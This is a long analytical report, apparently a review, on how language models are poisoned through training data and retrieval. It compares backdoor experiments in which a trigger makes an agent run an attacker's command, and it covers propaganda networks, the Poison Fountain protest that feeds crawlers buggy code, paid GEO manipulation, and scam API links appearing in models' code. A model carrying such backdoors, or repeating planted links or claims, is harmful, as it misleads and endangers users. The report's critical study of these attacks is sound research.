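| Aim | Favour one company over a rival | Run an attacker's program after a trigger |
| Weights | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
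| Poison at a rate of 0.1% | 2.6 to 52 million tokens, rising with model size | 100 million tokens at every size |
| Style of poison | Short questions and answers | Varied prose documents or imitation conversations |
| Post-training | Sample answers | Sample answers, preferences and reinforcement learning |
| Measure | Which of two sentences is more likely | Whether the command appears in any of 32 tries |

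The amount of poisoned data can't explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues' larger models were trained on more of it than the smaller ones, which should have made the larger models more likely to keep the preference.

The use of 32 tries can't explain the difference in results either. If every request to a given agent had the same chance of setting off the backdoor, the scores of 13.1% and 92.7% for the smallest and largest agents would correspond to about 0.4% and 8% per try, so the larger agent would still be much more vulnerable. Another difference between the measures is that Graf and colleagues could detect a slight preference that might never change a written answer, whereas Hu and colleagues counted only complete commands.

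The aim of the poisoning is a more likely explanation. Clean post-training contains many ordinary questions and balanced answers, which may weaken a preference between two companies. It probably never contains the trigger, so nothing in it counteracts the backdoor. If larger models learn more from each example, they would learn more from both the poison and any clean examples that counteract it. This would account for both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

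Post-training wore away the preference in Graf and colleagues' models but made Hu and colleagues' backdoor usable. The backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. It emerged once they had learned this format from sample answers, and the later stages barely changed it.

The style of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so their models must have seen the same ones many times. Hu and colleagues used far more varied texts, and think that stating the connection as a fact taught the models something they could apply in new situations. But plain text is not always better. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels marking the question and the answer, the preference disappeared from their largest model after post-training.

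Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, with no clear pattern by size. This is evidence against a simple rule that backdoors survive post-training and preferences fade. However, they used different post-training data, which may have done less to counteract the preferences. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant both kinds of poison in the same models and give them the same post-training.

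Evidence from fine-tuning mostly suggests that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models generally picked up more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was clear for answering harmful requests and for political bias, but not statistically significant for a backdoor that inserted insecure code. Larger models in Google's Gemma 2 family were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues did not train the poisoned models further on clean data, so they did not measure how well the harmful behaviour persists.

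### From experiments to commercial models

The largest model that any of these researchers pretrained with poison had 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training data. The estimate of 11 trillion tokens is for a model with 520 billion weights, so both figures are about 40 times larger. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the text. A fixed number of documents may still be enough at that scale, but that is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues add that developers now often finish pretraining on higher-quality text, and nobody knows how well the effects of poisoning survive this.

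The researchers also put the poisoned text directly into the training data, so it did not have to pass a commercial developer's curation. Curation would probably remove gibberish more often than prose that states a false fact. Graf and colleagues studied curation and its effects on models in separate experiments, so even they did not trace a planted comment from a web page to a change in a model's answer.

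All of these experiments used the researchers' own models or private fine-tuned copies, and none is evidence that anyone has poisoned a model the public uses. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. To learn more about commercial models, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and see which survive.

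## Campaigns that try to reach training data: propaganda, protest and paid promotion

Governments, protesters and advertisers all have reasons to change what chatbots tell people, and each has published large amounts of text on the web that seems at least partly meant for machines. Outsiders can often work out why someone published this text, but they can seldom tell whether a model learned from it.

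### The Pravda network

The best-known case is a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, estimates that the network has published millions of items, many of them made with AI tools. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes the sites mainly as aggregators that translate articles from pro-Kremlin sources in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

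One reason to think that the network writes for machines is that it publishes millions of translated articles, which a crawler can copy but nobody could read in full. The English-language site is also easy to crawl because its robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit, links to a sitemap that lists the addresses of the site's articles. DFRLab thinks this partly explains why Common Crawl has copied so many of them.

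Both facts also fit a simpler aim, which is to attract visitors from search engines. Ordinary news sites publish sitemaps for the same reason. DFRLab nevertheless considers it almost certain that the network means to shape models' answers, a practice that another research group, the American Sunlight Project, calls "LLM grooming". This is a reasonable inference from how the network operates, but DFRLab cites no plan or instruction from the people who run it. They may also care more about what chatbots find when they search the web than about what models learn in training.

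### The dispute over chatbots' answers

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The next month Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

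Part of the gap comes from what the two groups counted. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also say NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules. But different questions can't explain the whole gap, because five of the 13 in the later test came from NewsGuard's report.

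Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources are so scarce that unreliable ones dominate search results. They base this on the kind of question that produced the citations.

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

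Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have made the network appear in answers to all kinds of questions. That is doubtful, because planted text should have the most influence where it competes with the least honest text, so grooming could also make the network appear mainly in answers on thinly covered subjects. Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, since a network that translates everything will fill some voids even without targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but think the Pravda sites would then concentrate on obscure subjects.

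The chatbots in both tests could search the web while answering, so neither test shows what the models had learned in training. Copilot supplied nearly all the citations, which means it cited the network in roughly three out of ten answers. ChatGPT rarely if ever did. Because Copilot also ran on OpenAI's models, the difference more likely came from the two products' search systems than from their training data.

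The 21 false answers are harder to explain. Gemini gave 14 of them, and most of the 21 cited no Pravda page. The chatbots could have taken the claims from other websites, from pages they read but did not cite, or from their training data, or they could have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots made them up, because several supported the same false claims, but they did not test the other explanations.

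Their figure of 5% is also less precise than 416 answers would suggest. Three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again, so the figure is a better measure of how they handle the 13 claims tested than of how they handle Kremlin disinformation in general. The result is still good reason to doubt that chatbots repeat such claims a third of the time. To learn whether the network has changed a model, researchers would have to switch search off and compare models trained before and after the network grew.

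On this evidence, the network has achieved some retrieval poisoning, mostly through one chatbot and on obscure subjects. Showing that it has also poisoned training data requires separate evidence, which DFRLab looked for in Common Crawl.

### The DFRLab audit

DFRLab first checked whether Common Crawl had stored material from several propaganda operations. It then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorised any of that material by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. It used the base version, which has had no post-training and is less likely than a chatbot to comment on the article or refuse.

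| Material | What Common Crawl had stored | What Llama produced |
|---|---|---|
| The Pravda network's English-language site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not tested, because most of it is newer than the model's data |
| An RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 copies made in 2023 | The rest of the article, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Nothing recognisable |
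| News pages from Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms | Pages without any article text | Nothing recognisable |
| A 2023 press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster | The full text | Most of the release, almost word for word |

The Pravda pages reach the second level of evidence, collected. Their number has grown strikingly, but they are still a tiny part of the Common Crawl archive. Each batch contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one batch, they would make up about one in 50,000 items.

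It is hard to say how many of the Pravda pages would survive curation. The Olmo team kept about one document in eighty, and at that rate about 500 of the pages would reach a finished corpus. DFRLab stresses that 250 documents were enough to poison a model in Anthropic's experiments, but those documents planted a backdoor with a rare trigger, which clean text hardly ever contradicts. The Pravda pages would be contradicted by a great deal of honest reporting about the war in Ukraine in the same corpus. DFRLab's prediction that they "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" therefore goes beyond its evidence, although the risk may be real for obscure claims and in languages with little other text.

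The result for RT, a Russian state broadcaster, is stronger evidence of training. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a long RT article promoting the Kremlin's false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It could hardly have done so unless it had trained on the article or a copy published elsewhere, which puts the article at the third level.

But learning an ordinary RT article counts as accidental contamination under the definition used here, not poisoning, because RT publishes for people and nothing suggests that the article's author had language models in mind. A model that has memorised an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true. It may describe the biolabs story as false when asked, and having seen the article may even help it recognise the story. DFRLab does not report asking Llama about the laboratories, so the fourth level, changed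 behaviour, remains untested.

The "Reliable Russian News" pages might be missing because Meta filtered the site out. It is equally possible that the model was trained on the pages but didn't memorise them, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. DFRLab concludes only that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee its use in training, which is true in either case.

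Like online advertisements, Glassbridge's news stories are loaded by a script, so Common Crawl archived the pages without their text. The sites also carry paid press releases, which are written directly into the page, and Common Crawl stored those in full. Llama reproduced telephone numbers and web addresses from some of these releases. Companies pay to have press releases copied across many websites, which makes them easy for a model to memorise, whether or not anyone intended that.

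DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised", which is a broader claim than its results support. The results indicate that at least one large model trained on some state propaganda, and that Common Crawl now holds thousands of pages from the Pravda network, whose operators probably want to influence models. DFRLab has not shown that any model trained on those pages. It also gives only a few examples of successful completions and no success rate for a larger sample, so we can't tell from the audit how much propaganda Llama learned.

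In *The Digital Poisoners*, the developer Brandizzi reports a larger count, but it probably includes a good deal of ordinary journalism. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion non-English documents from Common Crawl for 306 web domains linked to the network, and found nearly 2 million matching documents from 2024 alone. The same search found 3,783 from 2013, a decade before the network's English-language site began to grow. About a third of the documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, which the search probably picked up. In a footnote, Brandizzi classes only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

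Brandizzi also found 28,918 matching documents in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Most were in the part that Nvidia rated high-quality. This is some evidence that pages from these domains get through filtering, and well-edited newspapers would probably score highly. If the 2.68% figure also held in Nemotron, which Brandizzi did not check, fewer than 800 of the documents would be hardcore propaganda.

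### State media in training data

Governments publish openly through state media as well as through propaganda sites disguised as independent news. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from openly state-backed media in the FineWeb corpus and its multilingual companion. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but separated editorially independent outlets from those under government control.

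In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media's share of the data fell over the same period. Multiplying the two shares gives the last two rows of the table.

| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets thus gained little overall. The main change was that independent outlets nearly vanished from the data, mostly after mid-2024, when many publishers began to block crawlers. A public broadcaster that blocks crawlers protects its work, but it also leaves less reporting in the data to counter propaganda.

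These figures depend somewhat on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classifications to every year. Those classifications count US government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled, although the same classifiers had considered them independent until then. With the 2022 classifications, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

The shares are much larger in some smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. More than half of those pages come from government-controlled outlets, which therefore supply about a tenth of all the Uyghur text. The figure for Belarusian is 7.8%, again mostly from controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk has almost the same share, 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

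These pages have survived curation, so any developer that trains on all of either collection trains on them. Li and colleagues tested the effect of state media through retrieval, by having four older models use it while answering questions about disputed territories. They found that a country's media shifted the answers towards that country's claims, but they did not train models to measure the effect of these pages as training data.

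For evidence on the effect of training, Li and colleagues cite *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. In that study, Waight, Yang and colleagues gathered more than 700,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages with the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions.

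Waight and colleagues checked the web addresses of the matching documents and found that only 12% came from a known government or news site. The rest had copied the wording from elsewhere. This may explain why Li and colleagues, who searched a different corpus by web address, found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages. Because of this copying, a developer who blocked every official site would still collect most of the official text.

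Waight and colleagues next tested whether commercial models had learned phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave versions of GPT and Claude the first ten words of such phrases, and the models supplied the next ten correctly in 3% to 10% of cases. The models completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often, so the companies had probably trained on state-coordinated material.

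To measure its effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model, on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same events, and a random sample of web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese questions about China's politics that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

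This experiment reaches the fourth level of evidence for Llama 2, because the researchers could compare the same model with and without the material. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Nine human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese answer no more often than chance. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to give more favourable answers about the governments of countries with less press freedom when people asked in the national language.

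State control may not be the explanation for part of this, since Chinese writers may be more favourable to China than English writers are, even when no official tells them what to write. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare a commercial model with a version trained without state media, and they rely on the agreement among six studies. Their case is fairly strong, particularly because scripted news had a greater effect than other Chinese news.

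Even so, it isn't a case of poisoning. Waight and colleagues say the process resembles training data poisoning but doesn't require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese government scripted news to influence newspaper readers, and models learned from it because it was plentiful and free. So there is better evidence that ordinary state media have affected models than that the Pravda network has. A government that noticed this could start publishing to influence models, and outsiders might see no difference in the articles.

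### Filtering out propaganda

Some developers already remove material of this kind from their training data. The Latvian company Tilde did so for TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first blocked web domains known for Russian propaganda and disinformation, using lists that drew on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data, so they used a program to sort the Russian-language documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

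The second step addresses the problem Waight and colleagues identified, because it can catch official wording on an unofficial site. But it removes documents by subject, not accuracy, so it also removes honest Russian-language reporting on the war. If some propaganda on those subjects got past the filter, for example in another language, the model would have trained on fewer honest reports that contradict it. Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the model's language skills and general knowledge, but did not report whether the filtering changed its answers about Russia or Ukraine.

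### Poison Fountain and the protest movement

Protesters are more open about their aims than propagandists. Artists were among the first to use poisoning as protest. Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool released in 2024, slightly alters a picture so that image generators trained on it learn the wrong things. It does not target language models, but it popularised the idea of resisting AI companies by spoiling the data they collect.

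Poison Fountain applies the idea to text and code. It launched in January 2026, stating that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project asks website owners to add hidden links, and crawlers that follow them receive a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*), but no one has publicly confirmed this. The same person described the project as a weapon and argued that regulation could no longer stop the technology.

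This is the clearest attempt at poisoning among these campaigns, because the organisers have explained their aim and method. They want to degrade models in general rather than plant a particular claim.

There is little information about how many websites take part. A blog post shared on bubbles.town in April 2026 reports that the project's Reddit community wanted to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of the year, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they actually serve. One sign of uptake is *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for the forum software Discourse that inserts the links into every page shown to visitors who haven't logged in. By default, however, it also uses robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away from the poisoned pages, so only crawlers that ignore the instruction receive the poison.

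Serving a terabyte a day is possible. In slides for a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, an experimenter described building a website for a fictitious company to attract as many crawlers as possible. The slides, *Feeding the Crawlers*, report that the site answered a billion requests in five months, for about 969 million different pages. At its busiest it sent 1.5 gigabits a second before compression, fast enough to serve a terabyte in about an hour and a half. Five crawlers made more than three quarters of the requests. The experimenter attributed the traffic that overwhelmed the server to Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models.

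The experiment shows that crawlers will copy a huge amount of worthless text from one site, but not that anyone trained on it. A developer can discard a billion pages by blocking a single domain. Poison Fountain's plan to spread links across many websites would make blocking harder, though the poison may still come from a few addresses. How much of it would survive curation depends heavily on the pipeline, as Zhang and colleagues found in their study of tools that obstruct crawlers. They traced output from such tools to Common Crawl and FineWeb, which meets the second level of evidence, and one harmless page came close to the third.

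Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. A small effect would be hard to detect, because the web already contained a lot of faulty code and developers test what their models write. If a new model were slightly worse at programming, there would be many other possible causes.

The movement's most visible success came through search. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai had been posting an invented story that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, AI summaries on the search engine DuckDuckGo reported that Vance had died and had infected President Trump, who had also died. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to the campaign and partly to the AI inventing connections between its sources. He also notes that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. DuckDuckGo can feed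 search results to those models without retraining them. There is no sign that the models had learned the story in training, so this was retrieval poisoning, although the campaigners would have liked to poison the training data.

The movement has attracted an audience. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group it calls r/poison had gained 46,000 followers since January. Followers may only read the posts, so the number doesn't show how many people plant false text. If the campaign worked, it would also affect people outside the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

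### Paid recommendations in China

Companies want chatbots to recommend their products. Marketing firms call this work generative engine optimisation, or GEO, after the search engine optimisation that websites use to rank higher on Google. Some of it is harmless, such as making accurate product information easier for an AI system to find. In China, a trade has developed in dishonest GEO, which people there call "AI poisoning".

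The state broadcaster CCTV exposed the trade on 15 March 2026, during its annual programme on consumer rights. For the investigation, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, supposedly featuring "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider then used the Liqing GEO Optimization System to write and publish more than a dozen promotional articles. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), published in China Daily, reports that two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband within hours, and that more were doing so three days later.

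China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that online shops such as Taobao and JD.com openly sold three-month GEO subscriptions for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year, and guaranteed them a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform. Its founder said that businesses all hoped others would refrain from AI poisoning "even as they themselves do it". These are a seller's claims, and one firm's client count is little evidence of how often the method works. But the prices show that some customers think it is worth paying for.

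Reports differ over what the trade manipulates. Cheng says it is the information that AI retrieves when it answers a question. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) calls the practice data poisoning. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further, stating that marketing firms "poison AI training data".

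The chatbots' answers appeared within hours, which suggests that they relied on search, as with the hot-dog article. Later events fit this explanation too. According to a personal blog, aritang, a video maker repeated the trick with another invented product the day after the broadcast. Meanwhile, chatbots began to identify the Apollo-9 correctly as CCTV's fake, because news reports had become the main source on it. If a model had learned about the wristband in training, its answers would not have changed so quickly.

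The companies' replies are less helpful. ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said its Qwen model's core reasoning ability was unaffected, which could be true even if Qwen had found the wristband through search and recommended it.

Chinese officials have also given the word "poisoning" a political meaning. Four days before the broadcast, a senior political adviser used the Communist Party's newspaper to list "model poisoning" among the dangers of AI, alongside the "infiltration" of values. China Media Project links the latter phrase to official warnings about hostile Western forces. A second machine-written database entry, OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large models. Its summary identifies no company, model or victim, so it is weak evidence that anyone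 in China sells training data poisoning, whereas CCTV showed retrieval poisoning on national television.

In August, after the broadcast, Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reported that the risk from abuse of GEO was growing sharply. Someone who invests based on a planted answer loses much more than someone who buys a disappointing wristband.

Sellers of GEO have little reason to target training data. Months usually pass between the end of a model's data collection and its release, so a customer with a three-month subscription might see no result before it expired. But the articles stay online after the subscription ends, many of them on platforms where anyone can post. A model later trained on them could favour a product whose maker stopped paying long before, though nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

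## Scam links and jailbreak prompts that models appear to have learned

Investigators of propaganda and protest campaigns can find the planted pages, but they find few signs of what those pages did to a model. In other cases, someone first sees a model recommend a fraudulent website or drop its safety rules, then infers that it learned to do so from poisoned data. The strength of that inference depends on how well they can rule out other explanations.

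### The $2,500 trading script

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader posting as r_ocky.eth asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a certain token, and later published the conversation. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, goes through the conversation in order.

ChatGPT first wrote a script for the Ethereum blockchain. The trader asked for Solana instead, and ChatGPT supplied a general script that used a legitimate library and left the user to fill in the trading platform. The trader then said the script had to buy from pump.fun, a popular site for trading Solana tokens. Pump.fun had no official API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) for this. ChatGPT's next script sent its requests to a service called SolanaApis and included the private key to the trader's wallet in them.

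Anyone with a wallet's private key controls everything in it. Legitimate trading services never ask for the key, because users can sign a transaction on their own computer and send only the signature. SolanaApis was a scam. The script contained errors, which the trader fixed over several more rounds with ChatGPT. Within 30 minutes of the corrected script running, someone had emptied the wallet of about $2,500.

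Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, reported that another wallet had collected more than $100,000. The trader suspected it was the thief's main wallet. There were probably other victims, but there is no evidence of how many had used ChatGPT.

### How the scammers promoted their service

The scammers had spread documentation for SolanaApis across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, where programmers look for code and advice. The security company Netcraft found blog tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories promoting the API. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, several fake GitHub accounts shared a program called Moonshot-Volume-Bot with the malicious API hidden inside. The accounts had detailed profiles, linked social media pages and believable coding histories.

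Netcraft concluded that the scammers made these accounts "to be indexed by AI training pipelines". Scam Sniffer, a blockchain security firm, made a similar claim about the GitHub user solanaapisdev. But scammers would also need convincing profiles and helpful tutorials to fool human programmers. Neither company has produced a plan or message showing that models were the target, and Netcraft sells a service that finds and removes such sites.

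Netcraft also found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of being written with AI coding tools. This is weak evidence that a tool supplied the link, because a programmer can find code through an ordinary search and paste it into a project that an AI helped write.

### Learned in training or found by search?

Early reports blamed ChatGPT's training. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the theft "AI poisoning", and Azuma thought phishing material had probably contaminated the training data. The heise online news report *ChatGPT* also blamed poisoned training data.

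The evidence suggests that ChatGPT used web search to answer the trader. The trader's screenshot shows a "sources" section, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. ChatGPT had gained a new search feature three weeks earlier, on 31 October. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), the feature was initially available to paying users and people on a waiting list. ChatGPT could search without the user requesting it, and a Sources button below the response opened a list of the pages it had used.

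The dates also make training an unlikely explanation. By Yu's account, the scammers registered the domain only two months before the theft, in about September 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the training data of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, ended in November 2023. OpenAI moved that cutoff to June 2024 only in January 2025. Pump.fun itself opened in January 2024, after the original cutoff, so GPT-4o could hardly have learned about a fake interface to it.

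The dates aren't quite proof, because a company can add newer material in post-training and it isn't certain which model answered the trader. OpenAI's logs would show whether ChatGPT had searched. Even without them, search is the much more likely explanation.

Chen and colleagues point out that the scammers' documentation closely matched the trader's request, since it described buying tokens from Pump.fun on Solana. That match would help a search engine find the page at least as much as it would help a model reproduce it from training data. The researchers exclude search tools from their study, so the theft they open with is probably not an example of the problem they measure.

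The theft did serious harm, but it probably resulted from retrieval poisoning. In a similar case, Netcraft asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, and the top link was a fake page made with Google's free website builder.

### Testing models without search

The Toronto researchers' experiment is better evidence about training, because the models had no search tool. It worked as follows:

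1. The researchers took two public lists of scam addresses, with about 307,000 entries in total, and found 28,570 pages that they could still read.
2. A language model read the visible text of each page and wrote programming requests based on it.
3. Four other models, or the same ones in a new role, wrote code for each request. They were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.
4. The researchers extracted every web address from the code and submitted it to three services that detect malicious sites. They counted an address as malicious if any of the three flagged it.

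The 265,114 requests produced about a million programs. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious link. The figure ranged from 3.2% to 5.9%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

An ordinary programmer's risk is probably far lower than 4.24%, because every request in the experiment was based on a scam page. The researchers had also asked for prompts that included several of the page's keywords and were "most likely to direct a large language model (LLM) to this specific webpage". Most programming requests, such as one for code to sort a list of names, have no connection to a scam page. Estimating the ordinary risk would require a sample of programmers' real requests.

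The researchers then built a harder test from the 3,150 requests that had led all four models to produce a malicious link. They kept all 1,159 requests that didn't mention a known scam site, added 400 chosen at random from the 1,991 that did, and then removed 182 that weren't really requests for code. They gave the remaining 1,377 to seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Requests that produced a malicious link | Requests refused | Completed programs with a malicious link |
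|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. When it did write a program, it was about as likely as GPT-5 to include a malicious link.

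These percentages are even less like a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers tested the newer models on a selection from the 1.2% of original requests that all four earlier models had failed on. Chen and colleagues call the result a stress test and warn against reading it as an expected rate.

The selection also makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. The researchers chose the 1,377 requests because GPT-4o had failed on all of them. When they ran it on the same requests again in November 2025, it failed on only 50%. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. Chance could also explain some of the fall, because a request that makes a model fail once won't necessarily do so every time. Four of the newer models failed on 43% to 47% of the requests, not much better than GPT-4o's second attempt.

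### Remembered, copied or guessed?

When a model answers without web search, a malicious link in its output can come from its training, from the user's request, or from a guess that happens to match a scam site.

The models probably took many of the links from the requests. Of the requests that all four models failed on, 63% mentioned a scam site, so a model needed only to copy the address or add a likely ending to it. One request asked for a script to work with the API of YoMix, a service that disguises where bitcoins came from, and gave its name with the ".IO" ending of a web address. Most of the models wrote code for an API on that domain, which the detection services flagged, though the models disagreed about the exact address. Grok Code Fast 1 labelled its version "Assumed" and advised the user to check the documentation.

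Chen and colleagues included this request because the address in the models' code differed from the scam page they started with. But a model that had never seen a page about YoMix could have produced the same code. To estimate how much the models had memorized, someone would have to count how many of the other requests revealed a name like this.

Netcraft's research shows that models also invent addresses. The company asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands, and got addresses on 97 domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered or had no active content. Some of the 28 may once have been real sites, but many were probably guesses. If a scammer later registered one of them, the model would appear to have learned the scam link from its training data.

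Netcraft counted each different login address once, however often the models gave it, so its figures don't support its warning that chatbots could misdirect over a third of the people who ask for a login page. A model that gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once would score 50%.

Copying and guessing probably don't explain all the links in the Toronto study. In the final test, the newer models produced links to 1,853 malicious domains in response to the 1,035 requests that didn't mention a known scam site. Of these domains, 748 were already on the researchers' lists. Scammers choose plausible names, so a model that guesses plausible names will match some of them, but 748 is a lot to match by luck. The other 1,105 domains are more ambiguous because many of the unlisted addresses didn't work when the researchers checked them. Those addresses could have belonged to short-lived scams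 or never existed.

At least some of the unlisted sites were real scams. The researchers reported sites they had found to MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet company that maintains one of the lists, and MetaMask confirmed 62 of the domains and added them to its list. A model may have learned these domains from pages that the lists had missed.

Chen and colleagues also found that the four earlier models had 2,029 malicious domains in common, nearly 60% of the average model's total. They take this as a sign that the companies' crawlers had collected the same scam pages. They may be right, but the models also answered the same requests, and a request that names a site would lead all of them to the same domain even if their training data did not overlap.

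Most plausibly, the models remembered some scam sites, copied others from the request and guessed the rest, in unknown proportions. Outsiders could narrow this down by comparing each domain's registration date with the model's training cutoff. If a domain was first registered after the cutoff, the model probably didn't learn it in pretraining.

### Were the scam pages written for models?

Even if a model learned a scam site in training, that counts as poisoning only if the scammer meant to influence a model. Most phishing pages work only if a person visits them and enters a password or connects a wallet. If a crawler copies such a page into training data, the contamination is accidental. GPT-4o's original training data ended about a year after ChatGPT came out, so most of the scam pages in it were probably written to deceive people.

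Chen and colleagues suppose that scammers write documentation to match what users will ask for, and they call the results a "data poisoning issue". Their experiment can't show that the scammers were targeting language models, because a page that closely matches a programmer's question will also rank well in an ordinary search engine.

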